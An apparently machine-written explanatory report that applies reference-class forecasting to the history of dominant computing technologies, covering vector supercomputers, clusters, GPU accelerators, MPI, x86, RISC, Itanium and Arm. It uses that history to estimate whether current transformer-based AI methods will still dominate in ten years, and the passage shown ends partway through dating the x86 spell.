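# How often dominant computing technologies are replaced within ten years, and what that suggests for current AI methods

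## Dominance, displacement and the ten-year question

In a field of computing, several designs tend to compete until one takes most of the new business, and engineers, customers and textbook writers adapt to it. Some winners lead for decades, while others lose to a rival within a few years. This history interests people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) because nearly all the leading AI systems of 2026 rest on a single family of methods, and it matters whether that family will still lead in 2036.

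Current AI methods belong to machine learning, in which a program improves from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. Training consists of repeatedly giving the network examples, measuring the error in its output and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error. The standard procedure for this is gradient descent. Deep learning trains networks with many layers. A network's architecture is the plan for how its units connect, which the designer fixes before training. Today's language models, which write text by predicting it piece by piece, mostly use the transformer, an architecture from 2017 in which each item of a sequence draws directly on the others through a mechanism called attention.

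Safety researchers have a practical reason to care how long current AI methods last. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers have to prepare safeguards before there is clear evidence of dangerous capabilities, and they find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030. They therefore favour safeguards that developers could add quickly to current methods, and they concentrate on capabilities that come from learning by gradient descent. This focus is sensible if current methods last, but if another approach replaces them before powerful systems arrive, part of the work will have to be redone.

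Some sceptics hold that language models will never reach general human-level ability, that AI needs a "new paradigm", and that the dangers are therefore remote. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander replied that the conclusion fails even if the premise is right, because the field's last major changes of method came only nine and sixteen years ago and the next could come soon. Both sides assume something about how long dominant methods usually last.

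### The outside view

People are bad at consulting that sort of record. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. They recommended an "external approach", in which the forecaster treats the problem as one of many and asks how such cases usually end. Later writers renamed this the outside view, in contrast to the inside view, which builds a forecast from the details of the single case. The set of past cases is the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within that set is its base rate.

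*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an episode from Kahneman's career that became the standard illustration of forecasting from similar cases. A team in Israel was writing a curriculum for a new high-school subject, and its members privately estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team continued and took eight years. Kahneman, writing in McKinsey Quarterly, called the accuracy of the expert's second estimate a fluke. He claimed only that a well-chosen class gives a forecaster a rough range.

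The inside view can mislead partly because it requires combining small probabilities, which Kahneman and Tversky argued people do poorly by intuition. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. Someone who examines each present rival to the transformer and finds each unlikely to win can likewise underestimate the chance that one of them will.

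Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a method. Rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than their planners forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more, with no improvement over the 70 years for which cost data exist. He reasoned that poor data and clumsy models were not to blame, because their errors would average out near zero. For roads, he used 172 completed projects, 80% of which overran by 32% or less. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32% to the estimate, whatever the details of the particular road.

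Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003, and Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun then fell from 38% to 5%. The 38% figure comes from an older Treasury study because the government no longer held the original records, and other things in British construction may also have changed. Park's comparison with the United States, where planners had largely ignored the method, adds a little support. British projects beat their target for finishing within budget by 12%, while American projects fell short of theirs by 17%. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found that most direct comparisons favoured the method over its competitors. They also report a long-standing criticism that the method corrects the size of an error without explaining the error.

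Evidence from fields other than construction is more limited. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Comparison classes were the first of ten items on the training checklist, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the outside view.

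Using a base rate does not mean throwing away what one knows about the case. Kahneman and Tversky gave a rule for mixing the two:

estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive guess − class average)

Here *r* measures how well guesses of this type have predicted outcomes, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books in its category average 4,000, and the editor can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Then *r* is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. For AI methods, *r* would have to come from a record of how often experts have picked the winner among rival technologies. A forecaster without such a record should probably stay near the class average.

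Technologies are a more awkward reference class than roads. There are far fewer of them, and Flyvbjerg conceded that choosing the class is harder when the thing in question is new and unfamiliar. Memory is also a poor guide, because spectacular collapses are easier to recall than technologies that simply carried on. Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing unlike cases by changing the quantity measured. The costs of two development projects in different industries may not be comparable even when their percentage overruns are. Years of dominance can serve the same purpose. A supercomputer and a translation program have little in common, but we can count the years each held first place in its field.

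### Dating a spell

In this report, a technology becomes dominant when it accounts for more than half of the new systems, results or spending in a field, on a stated measure. It is displaced when a rival overtakes it on the same measure. The years between the two events are a spell. If the technology still leads at the time of measurement, the spell is unfinished (statisticians say censored) and its final length is unknown.

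*Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) reviews research on how industries converge on standard products. It quotes a 1990 definition by Anderson and Tushman, under which a design is dominant if it takes over 50% of new sales or installations and holds that share for at least four years. The rule here uses the same 50% threshold but drops the four-year minimum, because a minimum would exclude the shortest spells of dominance, which matter most for counting quick displacements. Without one, a single unusual year in noisy data can look like a spell.

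The rule applies to new systems, because old ones stay in service long after buyers have moved on. A technology that falls to 45% of the market has not yet been displaced if its nearest rival has 30%.

Most of the room for disagreement is in how to measure dominance. Murmann and Frenken's survey includes studies that used sales revenue, the value of shipments, or the share of models on the market with a given feature. AI forecasters often use test results. In May 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on whether transformers would still hold the best scores on most language tests on January 1, 2027, and 19 forecasters put the chance at 98%. A method could lead on most tests and still be used in only a minority of the systems people run.

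A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of measure can shift the dates. Suppose a machine called Alder replaces an older type and is later replaced by another machine, Birch. An Alder costs four times as much as either of the others.

| Year | Alder, share of machines sold | Birch, share of machines sold | Alder, share of spending | Birch, share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
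| 2 | 22% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| 4 | 45% | 0% | 77% | 0% |
| 5 | 55% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| 10 | 52% | 48% | 81% | 19% |
| 11 | 46% | 54% | 77% | 23% |
| 16 | 22% | 78% | 53% | 47% |
| 17 | 18% | 82% | 47% | 53% |

By machines sold, Alder becomes dominant in year 5 and Birch displaces it in year 11, six years later. By spending, Alder is dominant from year 2 to year 17, or fifteen years. Whether Alder was replaced within ten years therefore depends on the measure. Neither measure is wrong, since a chip maker deciding what to build might care about spending, and a programmer deciding what to learn might care about the number of machines. But anyone who chooses the measure after seeing the dates can pick the one that gives the answer they want.

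### Two ten-year questions

"How often are dominant technologies replaced within ten years?" can mean either what share of periods of dominance ended within ten years of their start, or how likely a technology that has already led for some time is to be replaced in the next ten. The two questions can have quite different answers.

Suppose ten technologies were dominant for 3, 5, 6, 8, 12, 14, 15, 25, 30 and 40 years. Four of them were displaced within ten years, so a new leader's chance of being displaced within a decade is 40%. For a technology that has already led for nine years, only the six that lasted at least that long are relevant. Three of those (12, 14 and 15) ended before year 19, so its chance of being displaced in the next decade is 50%. For a technology that has led for sixteen years, three cases remain, one of which ended within the following ten years, so the chance drops to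 a third. With so few cases, the estimate changes erratically with age, and a different list could as easily have made it rise.

Current AI methods are already dominant, so the relevant figure is their chance of being displaced from now on. The share of past periods of dominance that ended within ten years of starting is easier to collect, and people quote it as though it settled the matter. Periods of dominance that have not ended complicate both figures. A technology that became dominant four years ago and still leads has neither lasted ten years nor failed to, so counting it as either distorts the result.

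A spell of dominance starts only when a technology takes more than half of its field, which may be years after its invention and may happen at different times in different fields. Alexander instead counts the transformer's nine years from its invention in 2017, and then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a thing's expected remaining life equals its present age.

### Levels of description

The count also depends on how one defines a technology. Hard disks, the subject of two studies in Murmann and Frenken's survey, are an example. The industry moved from removable packs of discs to the Winchester design, in which the discs stay fixed inside the drive. Manufacturers then kept that design while they shrank the discs from 14 inches across to 8, then 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. These changes count as repeated displacements if the technology is a disc size, but only as component changes if it is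 the Winchester drive. Murmann and Frenken point out that no two artefacts are the same at the finest level of detail and all are the same at the coarsest, so the level has to come from the purpose of the inquiry.

AI methods nest in the same way. Alexander arranges them as a family tree: neural networks from the 1950s, networks of several layers from 1967, modern deep learning from 2010, and the transformer from 2017. A new architecture trained by gradient descent could replace the transformer while deep learning remained dominant. Sceptics who call for a new paradigm differ on how much would change. By Alexander's account, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the first generally capable systems may come from deep learning without language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else. If LeCun is right, safety methods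 that need only a network trained by gradient descent could still work, but a tool built around the inner workings of attention might become obsolete along with the transformer.

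## Supercomputers: vector machines, clusters and graphics processors

Supercomputers are the fastest computers of their time, and governments, universities and companies buy them for work such as weather forecasting, weapons research and engineering. They offer the best record for dating spells of dominance, because the TOP500 project has ranked the 500 fastest known machines every June and November since 1993. The ranking uses Linpack, a program that measures how fast a machine solves a very large set of linear equations. Speeds are in flop/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. TOP500's *Worldwide Statistics* gives the combined speed of the machines on the first list as 1.17 teraflop/s (trillion flop/s). The November 2026 list totalled 19.57 exaflop/s (million trillion flop/s), about 17 million times as much, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews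 in *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

The list has some weaknesses as a record. It counts machines in service, so a new design reaches half of the list some time after it reaches half of purchases. That delay is probably growing, since only 27 machines were new in November 2026, the lowest number ever (TOP500, 2026). The list also omits machines whose owners do not submit results. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, counts two very large Chinese machines that never appeared in the ranking. He also complains that cloud and telecoms companies enter machines that do no scientific work, and leaves those out of his analyses.

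### Vector processors and the Cray line

Scientific programs spend much of their time doing the same arithmetic on long columns of numbers, such as adding a correction to the air pressure at each of thousands of points on a map. An ordinary, or scalar, processor needs a separate instruction for each pair of numbers, while a vector processor has instructions that cover a whole column. It copies a batch of numbers from memory into a vector register, a small and very fast store inside the processor, and feeds them through the adder as if on an assembly line.

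Suppose an addition takes six steps. A processor that finishes each addition before starting the next needs 64 × 6 = 384 steps to add 64 pairs of numbers. A vector processor works like an assembly line, with a new pair entering at every step. The first result appears after six steps and the other 63 follow one step apart, for 69 steps in all. The gain is smaller with fewer pairs. Four pairs take 24 steps on the first processor and 9 on the second, and any delay in starting up the line reduces the gain further.

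Cray Research delivered the first Cray-1 to the Los Alamos laboratory in 1976. According to *The marketplace of high-performance computing* (Strohmaier et al., 1999), it was more than ten times as fast as the scalar machines of the day. Its main competitor, Control Data Corporation's Cyber 205, had no vector registers and streamed numbers straight from memory, so its vector operations were slow to start and it was fast only on long vectors. Its theoretical top speed was much higher than the Cray-1's, but Parallel.ru's *Vector Processors* notes that the difference on real programs was much smaller.

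The Cray-1 was also the fastest scalar machine of its time, which mattered because no program consists entirely of arithmetic on columns of numbers. If a program spends 80% of its time on column arithmetic and a vector unit does that part ten times as fast, the running time falls from 1 to 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, a speed-up of 3.6. Doubling the speed of the vector unit raises the speed-up only to 4.2, while doubling the speed of the scalar unit raises it to 5.6.

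In the 1980s software became as important as speed. Cray offered standard Fortran, a version of the Unix operating system, and compilers that automatically found the columns of numbers in a program. Software companies then adapted their products to Cray machines, and car makers and oil companies bought them. Control Data's subsidiary ETA Systems built a machine with a higher peak speed than the competing Cray but neglected the operating system and programming tools, and Control Data closed it in 1989. According to a University of Mannheim count reproduced by Strohmaier and colleagues, the number of vector computers installed worldwide grew from 187 in 1986 to 530 in 1992, with Cray's share at about 60% throughout. The number was still rising steeply in 1992, a year before the first TOP500 list, although the machines that would replace vector computers were already on sale.

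### The attack of the killer micros

Vector machines faced competition from the microprocessor, a complete processor on one chip. Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory coined the phrase "attack of the killer micros" for this challenge around 1990. Vector machines used custom circuits made in tiny numbers (Cray sold 65 Cray-1s). Microprocessors were made in large numbers for desktop workstations, so each cost far less to make, and redesigns in the 1980s had made them much faster.

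One microprocessor was still much slower than a vector processor. Intel's i860, advertised as a "Cray on a chip", ran far below its advertised speed in sustained use. Advocates of microprocessors argued that a buyer could combine many of them and get the same performance for less money. Vector machines were harder to expand because all their processors shared one memory, and even the largest Cray vector machine of 1995 had only 32 processors. Massively parallel machines gave each processor its own memory and connected the processors by a network, so builders could keep adding more.

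The first TOP500 lists date from the middle of this change. In June 1993 Cray had 40% of all the systems and 60% of the vector systems, which implies that vector machines made up about two-thirds of the list. Their lead was smaller in total performance. TOP500 (1994) gave massively parallel machines 43% of installed performance worldwide, with 59% in the United States, 34% in Europe and 8% in Japan. By that measure, the move away from vector machines was much further along in the United States than in Japan.

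American policy also favored commercial microprocessors. The Department of Energy's Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), which simulated nuclear weapons, bought a series of very large machines built from them. ASCI Red, which led the TOP500 from 1997 to 2000, ran on thousands of Intel Pentium Pro chips. *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 2005) describes the American approach as generally giving supercomputer makers no direct support and relying on technology that had already succeeded in business. Lower down the TOP500, microprocessor machines from the workstation makers took over in the mid-1990s. TOP500 (2001) found that every vector system still on the list came from Japan.

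Price was only part of the reason. HPCwire's *NEC Does Some Vector Addition* (2007) argues that scientific programs had come to mix many kinds of algorithm, some of which needed a fast scalar processor more than fast column arithmetic. The 80% example above shows the same weakness, which grows as the share of column arithmetic falls.

Around 2000 most machines on the Top500 list used workstation processors from companies such as IBM and Sun, and only six used Intel chips. Clusters of ordinary computers joined by an off-the-shelf network then spread quickly, from seven systems on the list in November 1999 to 294 in November 2004. For programs that needed little communication between computers, they gave roughly ten times the performance for the money. Over the same period Intel's chips became fast enough for scientific work. They were in 119 systems in mid-2003 and 189 at the end of that year,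 according to *Supercomputers* (2004), and in 318 by November 2004. Most of these were x86 processors, the family used in ordinary PCs. By June 2008 more than 80% of the systems used x86 chips from Intel or AMD, according to Scientific Computing World (2014).

### The Earth Simulator

Japan's Earth Simulator, a vector machine that NEC built for climate research, entered the list in first place in 2002, in the middle of this shift. It had 5,120 processors and a Linpack speed of 35.86 teraflop/s. The American ASCI Q, in second place, reached 7.73 teraflop/s, according to Parallel.ru's copy of a list from that period. The Earth Simulator also ran many scientific programs at unusually high efficiency. It kept first place until IBM's BlueGene/L passed it in November 2004.

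Strohmaier and colleagues report that American researchers called the Earth Simulator "Computnik", after the Soviet satellite, and began vigorously debating whether relying on commodity chips had been a mistake. But the machine had cost about 500 million dollars, including its building, and few buyers could afford anything similar. The number of clusters kept rising the whole time it was the world's fastest computer. Judging dominance by the fastest machine alone would therefore suggest a vector revival in 2002, when vector machines were a small and shrinking minority of the TOP500 list.

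### Machines with graphics processors

The second large change, the use of graphics processors (GPUs), brought back some of the vector idea in a cheaper form. GPUs were first designed for drawing images, which means doing the same calculation for many points at once, so they have a very large number of simple arithmetic units. In a supercomputer, a GPU works as an accelerator, which means an ordinary processor runs the program and hands it the heavy arithmetic. Günsch's *445.000 im Durchschnitt* gives the example of the American machine Frontier, where only about 600,000 of the roughly nine million processor cores are in ordinary processors and the rest are in GPUs.

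The number of Top500 supercomputers with accelerators grew slowly. The Register's *Top500* (2013) counted 62 in November 2012 and 53 in June 2013, of which 42 used GPUs and 11 used another type of chip from Intel. Twelve years later the number passed half of the list, with 255 systems in November 2025 and 276 in June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). For November 2026, Günsch reports 293 (58.6%) and ServerNews reports 291.

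| List | Processors, share of the 500 systems | Machine type, share of the 500 systems |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | Vector: about 67% | Massively parallel machines a minority |
| November 1999 and 2000 | Intel: 1.2% (2000) | Clusters: 1.4% (1999) |
| November 2004 | Intel: 63.6% | Clusters: 58.8% |
| June 2008 | x86 (Intel and AMD): over 80% | |
| June 2013 | Intel: 80.6%; AMD: 10%; IBM Power: 8.4% | With accelerators: 10.6% |
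| November 2025 | Intel: 57%; AMD: 35.6% | With accelerators: 51% |
| November 2026 | Intel: 50.4%; AMD: 39.8% | With accelerators: 58.6% |

The Intel and AMD figures in the last rows are for ordinary processors, which accelerated machines also contain. These chips are still in nearly every machine but do much less of the arithmetic than they once did.

The change came earlier in share of performance than in number of systems. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) found that when accelerated machines made up only just over half of the systems, they held 86.2% of the combined peak performance. Peak speed is the theoretical maximum, and using it favors accelerated machines because they tend to reach a smaller part of it on Linpack. Machines without accelerators had 3.05 exaflop/s of peak speed, and the Linpack total for all 500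 systems was 14.99 exaflop/s. Even if the machines without accelerators had run Linpack at their full peak speed, the accelerated ones would still have supplied about 80% of the total.

The two shares differ so much because accelerated machines are larger. In November 2025 the average accelerated system had about six times the peak speed of the average system without accelerators. The performance share therefore passed half well before 2025, most likely in 2022, when Frontier joined the list and alone supplied roughly a quarter of the list's total performance. The 2022 date is an estimate from the sizes of the largest machines.

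New purchases shifted to accelerators before the list as a whole did. Of the 45 machines that joined in November 2025, 34 had accelerators. Under the stricter reading of the common rule, which counts only new systems, the replacement date measured by number of machines would also fall somewhat before 2025.

The fastest machine of 2026 is again an exception. LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, took first place in June with 2.198 exaflop/s, and TOP500 describes its design as CPU-only, with no accelerators. It accounts for about 11% of the list's total performance. Its processors do contain vector units, as most modern processors do. Morgan attributes the design to China's wish to make its own computing chips, and to the simplicity of a machine whose practical limits are space and electricity, which a government can pay for. Like the Earth Simulator, it reflects one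 state's priorities more than the market's, and the number of accelerated systems rose again on the following list.

### Why MPI survived

Programs for these machines changed less than the hardware did. When each processor has its own memory, a program has to move data between memories explicitly. The Message Passing Interface (MPI), a standard from 1994, defines common commands for this. In a weather model, for example, each processor might hold one patch of the map. After every time step, it exchanges the values along the edges of its patch with its neighbours. Other commands combine results from all the processors, for instance to find the strongest wind anywhere on the map.

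Strohmaier and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the change from vector machines to massively parallel ones had forced programmers to rework libraries and applications on a large scale, because the best way to arrange a program for a vector machine was seldom the best way to divide it among many processors. Rival approaches, such as High-Performance Fortran, tried to leave more of the work to the compiler. Some important programs on the Earth Simulator used a Japanese version of High-Performance Fortran, but elsewhere users largely abandoned the language because compilers could not find enough of the parallelism without help from the programmer.

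The change to accelerators was different because it took place inside the node, one of the separate computers that make up a cluster. A GPU replaced the ordinary processor for the heavy arithmetic, but the nodes still had separate memories and still had to exchange the edges of their patches. Programmers could rewrite the inner calculation for the GPU and keep the MPI commands around it. MPI also specifies what a message must do but not how, so old programs could run on a faster network. This explanation for MPI's survival is an inference from how the machines work, and nobody has tested it against alternatives such as the cost of rewriting so many programs. It also fits machines without accelerators, since Morgan notes that China's all-CPU designs simply use MPI to spread the work.

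### The spells

Dating the start of vector machines' dominance takes some judgement, since nobody kept a ranking before 1993. Strohmaier and colleagues say that "supercomputer" and "vector computer" meant the same thing for more than a decade before the early 1990s, which suggests a start around 1980, a few years after the first Cray-1. The dominance ended between late 1993, when vector machines still led worldwide on both measures, and the later 1990s, and 1995 is a reasonable middle estimate. The dates for MPI are the roughest, because there is no regular count of its users.

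| Technology | Measure | Dominant from | Displaced | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector machines | Number of systems | about 1980 | about 1995 | about 15 years |
| Microprocessor machines without accelerators | Number of systems | about 1995 | 2025 | about 30 years |
| Microprocessor machines without accelerators | Total performance | about 1995 | about 2022 | about 27 years |
| Machines with accelerators | Number of systems | 2025 | unfinished | 1 year so far |
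| Machines with accelerators | Total performance | about 2022 | unfinished | about 4 years so far |
| MPI | Programs for large parallel machines | late 1990s | unfinished | over 25 years so far |

Both completed periods of dominance lasted more than ten years, and reasonable changes to the dates do not alter that. Even if vector machines became dominant only in 1984, when Cray stopped making the Cray-1, they remained dominant for about eleven years. The result depends more on how machines are grouped. The table treats all machines that do their arithmetic on ordinary microprocessors as one technology. Grouping machines by how they were put together would show faster turnover between 1993 and 2004, from vector multiprocessors to massively parallel and shared-memory machines and then to clusters, with the intermediate types together lasting roughly a decade.

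## The x86 instruction set

A processor can carry out only the commands in its instruction set, a fixed list of operations such as "add these two numbers" or "fetch this value from memory". Programmers rarely write these commands themselves. A compiler translates their code into the instructions of one processor family, and the software company sells the translated version. In *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, Patterson (2023) calls the instruction set the most important interface in a computer because it determines which software the hardware can run.

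A program compiled for one instruction set will not run directly on another. Supercomputer centres could change processors partly because they wrote many of their own programs and could recompile them. Personal computer owners have only the compiled programs, so they need new versions of every program from software companies, which have little reason to make them until many customers have switched.

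Most personal computers use the x86 instruction set, which began as a stopgap. In the 1970s a far more ambitious Intel design was running years late, so the company gave a second team 52 weeks to produce a simpler chip, the 8086. The team designed the instruction set in ten person-weeks, mainly by widening an older 8-bit one to 16 bits. IBM considered a Motorola chip for its first PC, but Motorola could not meet the schedule. The PC went on sale in 1981 with a version of the 8086, other companies built compatible machines, and a huge amount of x86 software followed.

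### The RISC challenge

By then instruction sets had become elaborate, with single instructions that took many steps to carry out. IBM researchers found that programs restricted to the simple instructions of one IBM machine ran up to three times as fast. On the VAX, a popular computer from Digital Equipment, a fifth of the instructions took up 60% of the chip's internal control code but only 0.2% of the running time. Reduced instruction set computers (RISC) left such instructions out. x86 belongs to the older style, which RISC designers called complex instruction set computers (CISC).

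The argument for RISC rests on a formula:

time per program = instructions per program × clock cycles per instruction × time per clock cycle

Engineers at Digital found that a CISC machine needed about 75% as many instructions as a RISC machine, but five to six times as many clock cycles per instruction. Multiplying 0.75 by 5.5 gives about 4, so the RISC machine was roughly four times as fast at the same clock speed.

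RISC chips were the fastest microprocessors for about fifteen years, and in 1991 their supporters tried to take over the PC market. Compaq, Microsoft, Digital, the RISC chip maker MIPS and the software company Santa Cruz Operation announced a common design to succeed x86 PCs, according to a keynote at ISCA (2013), a conference on computer architecture. The alliance soon broke up. In 1992 Digital introduced its own rival RISC instruction set, Alpha.

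Intel responded in 1995 with the Pentium Pro, which translated x86 instructions into simpler internal ones called micro-operations. For example, one x86 instruction can add a number to a value held in memory. The chip splits it into three steps that load the value, add the number and store the result. It can then overlap and reorder these steps as a RISC chip would. Lighterra's *Modern Microprocessors* notes that x86 chips generally need more stages to process each instruction because of the extra decoding. But a 1995 comparison found that the Pentium Pro reached 80 to 90% of the speed of a leading Alpha chip, although the Alpha was more than twice as fast on programs heavy in floating-point arithmetic.

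x86 chips needed only to come close to RISC chips in speed because they were cheaper and ran far more programs. Intel and its competitor AMD could spread the cost of 500-person design teams over hundreds of millions of PCs. The RISC makers split a smaller market among five incompatible instruction sets, so software companies had to prepare a separate version of their programs for each. By 2000 x86 dominated both desktop computers and small servers, which supply websites and other services over a network.

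The x86 instruction set survived this challenge, but chips no longer executed most of it directly. In a talk reported by the chip-design software company Cadence, Patterson said that CISC seemed to have won while RISC had really won "under the hood".

### Itanium

The next challenge to x86 came from Intel itself. A 32-bit address can distinguish about four billion bytes of memory, and large servers were beginning to exceed that in the 1990s. Intel and Hewlett-Packard designed a new 64-bit instruction set, Itanium, to replace x86. The compiler would group up to six operations that could run at the same time, so the chip would not need complicated circuits to find them.

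This worked well for regular numerical programs. But in ordinary software, a compiler cannot know how long a value will take to arrive from memory or which way a program will branch, while a chip that detects both as it runs can adapt. The computer scientist Donald Knuth later said that the compilers Itanium needed were "basically impossible to write". Old x86 programs also ran poorly on Itanium chips.

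AMD made a smaller change, extending x86 to 64 bits. Its chips, on sale from 2003, ran existing 32-bit programs at full speed, so customers could move to 64-bit ones at their own pace. Intel adopted AMD's extension the next year, and Itanium survived only in a small range of servers. Even Intel, which owned x86, failed to move its customers to another instruction set.

### Phones and the growth of a new market

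Arm designs RISC processors and licenses them to other companies. Phone makers wanted to combine a processor with radio, graphics and other circuits on a single chip, and Arm's licences let them do so. They cared about chip size and battery life as much as speed, and they had no x86 programs to preserve. Intel got its Atom processor into a few phones, but Arm took nearly the whole phone market.

Hardly any PC buyers had switched to Arm when x86's share fell. Suppose the world buys 300 million x86 computers a year and nothing else, then also starts buying 700 million Arm phones a year. The x86 share falls from 100% to 30% even if every PC owner stays with it. The growth of a new market can displace an old technology in this way even while the old technology's sales are still rising each year.

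The figures are close to this pattern. Shipments of x86 processors rose until 2011, four years after the first iPhone, when they reached about 350 million. They have since declined but not collapsed. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* gives 68.93 million for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about 275 million a year.

### Does the instruction set affect speed and power?

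Some engineers attributed Arm's success in phones to its instruction set, and thought that translating x86 instructions wasted power. Blem, Menon and Sankaralingam (2013), in *Power Struggles*, tested this with two Arm chips of the kind used in phones, the Cortex-A8 and Cortex-A9, and two Intel chips, the Atom for small laptops and the Core i7 for desktops. They ran 26 phone, desktop and server workloads on each chip, with the same Linux version and compiler.

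On typical programs the i7 was about six to eight times as fast as the A9, partly because its clock ran 3.4 times as fast. The A9 also took 1.7 to 2.5 times as many clock cycles. The chips executed similar numbers of instructions because the compiler mostly chose simple x86 instructions. Blem and colleagues traced most of the largest remaining gaps to features such as better branch prediction and larger caches of recently used data, which a designer can build for either instruction set. The instruction set did affect a few programs. One chemistry program needed four times as many instructions on Arm, which lacked x86's special instructions for functions such as sines and logarithms.

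Each chip's power use reflected its purpose. The i7 drew about twenty times as much power as the A9. But after adjustment to the same clock speed and manufacturing process, the Atom drew about 40% less than the A8. Battery drain depends on energy per task, and the Atom used slightly less of it than the A8 because it finished sooner. The i7 used 1.7 to 3.3 times as much energy as the A9. Blem and colleagues call this "only slightly more", which somewhat understates the difference.

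They concluded that the choice between RISC and CISC was irrelevant for chips of this size, though they accepted that x86 would be too heavy for the tiny controllers in simple appliances. The study compared only four chips, built by different teams, and could not measure the translation circuits separately, so it supports a small penalty for x86 better than it supports none. *A Tale of Two Processors* (Isen, John and John, 2009) had found similar speeds for an Intel chip and one of IBM's RISC chips. If the instruction set matters this little, there was no strong technical reason for PC owners to leave x86 or for phone makers to adopt it.

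### Macs and cloud servers

Apple began moving the Mac from x86 to its own Arm chips in 2020. It was unusually well placed to do so because it makes both the computer and the operating system, and had already changed the Mac's instruction set twice. It also supplied software that translated existing x86 programs. Windows PCs have mostly stayed with x86.

Mercury Research, an independent firm that counts processor shipments, put Arm at 13.6% of PCs in the third quarter of 2025. heise's *AMD takes further x86 market share from Intel* reports that most of these were Apple's. By the second quarter of 2026 the share had reached a record 15.3%, according to TechRadar's *CPU shipments fall as consumers pay the cost for price rises*, though Mercury warned that its Arm estimates are less certain than its x86 ones. Many headlines about market share compare only Intel and AMD. For example, *AMD Snatches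 More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) gives Intel 66.1%, but this is a share of x86 chips and excludes Arm.

The large cloud companies are also well placed to switch because they run much of their own software on machines they specify. Amazon, Google and Microsoft now design Arm server processors, and Nvidia sells Arm processors alongside its GPUs. However, independent counts of Arm's share of servers range from about a seventh to nearly a half.

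Mercury's estimate of Arm's share of server chips, 13.6% for the second quarter of 2026, is the lowest. The research firm TrendForce puts Arm just above 10% in 2025 and above 20% in 2026, and forecasts 30% for 2027 (蘇, 2026, *NVIDIA Vera CPU助攻！Arm市占2027年看衝3成 挑戰Intel、AMD版圖*). Mercury's figure is probably lower partly because it defines server chips broadly, including x86 processors for networking and storage equipment. When Mercury counts only Intel's and AMD's main server lines, AMD's share of x86 server chips rises from 34.5% to 46.4%, which implies that these lines make up about three-quarters of the x86 total. On this narrower definition, Arm's share would be about 17% if its chip count stayed the same.

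x86 has nearly lost its lead in server revenue. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), from the market researcher IDC, reports that servers without x86 processors accounted for 44.8% of spending in the second quarter of 2026. This measure counts the price of the whole machine, and a server with GPUs cost about $170,000 on average, against $13,000 for one without any accelerator. When a GPU server has an Arm processor, the price of all its other hardware therefore counts toward Arm's total.

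Non-x86 servers brought in $58.7 billion of revenue in the first quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45 percent of data center market revenue*, and IDC (2026) attributes $53.0 billion of that to servers with accelerators. That leaves under $6 billion for ordinary servers, about 16% of the roughly $35 billion spent on them, which is close to the share Mercury reports by number of chips. Among accelerated servers, Arm had already overtaken x86, with $53.0 billion in revenue to x86's $34.6 billion.

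| Field and measure | Period | Arm or non-x86 share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs, number | Q3 2025 | 13.6% | heise |
| PCs, number | Q2 2026 | 15.3% | TechRadar |
| Server processors, number | 2025 | just over 10% | 蘇 |
| Server processors, number | Q2 2026 | 13.6% | TechRadar |
| Server processors, number | 2026 (full-year estimate) | over 20% | 蘇 |
| All servers, revenue | Q2 2026 | 44.8% | Stolarski and colleagues |
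| Servers with accelerators, revenue | Q1 2026 | about 60% | IDC |

Wang's *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud* (2026) reports that Arm claims more than 50% of the market among hyperscale cloud companies, which operate the largest data centres. These are the customers most likely to use Arm's designs, so the claim is consistent with a much lower share of all servers. DIGITIMES's *Agentic AI 浪潮來襲* (2026) forecasts that Arm will reach 41% of all server processor shipments in 2030, or perhaps half if several trends all exceed expectations.

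### Dating the spell

Compatible PCs probably passed half of personal computer sales in the mid-1980s. The later dates are also approximate, especially for when dominance began in accelerated servers, which were a very small market around 2010.

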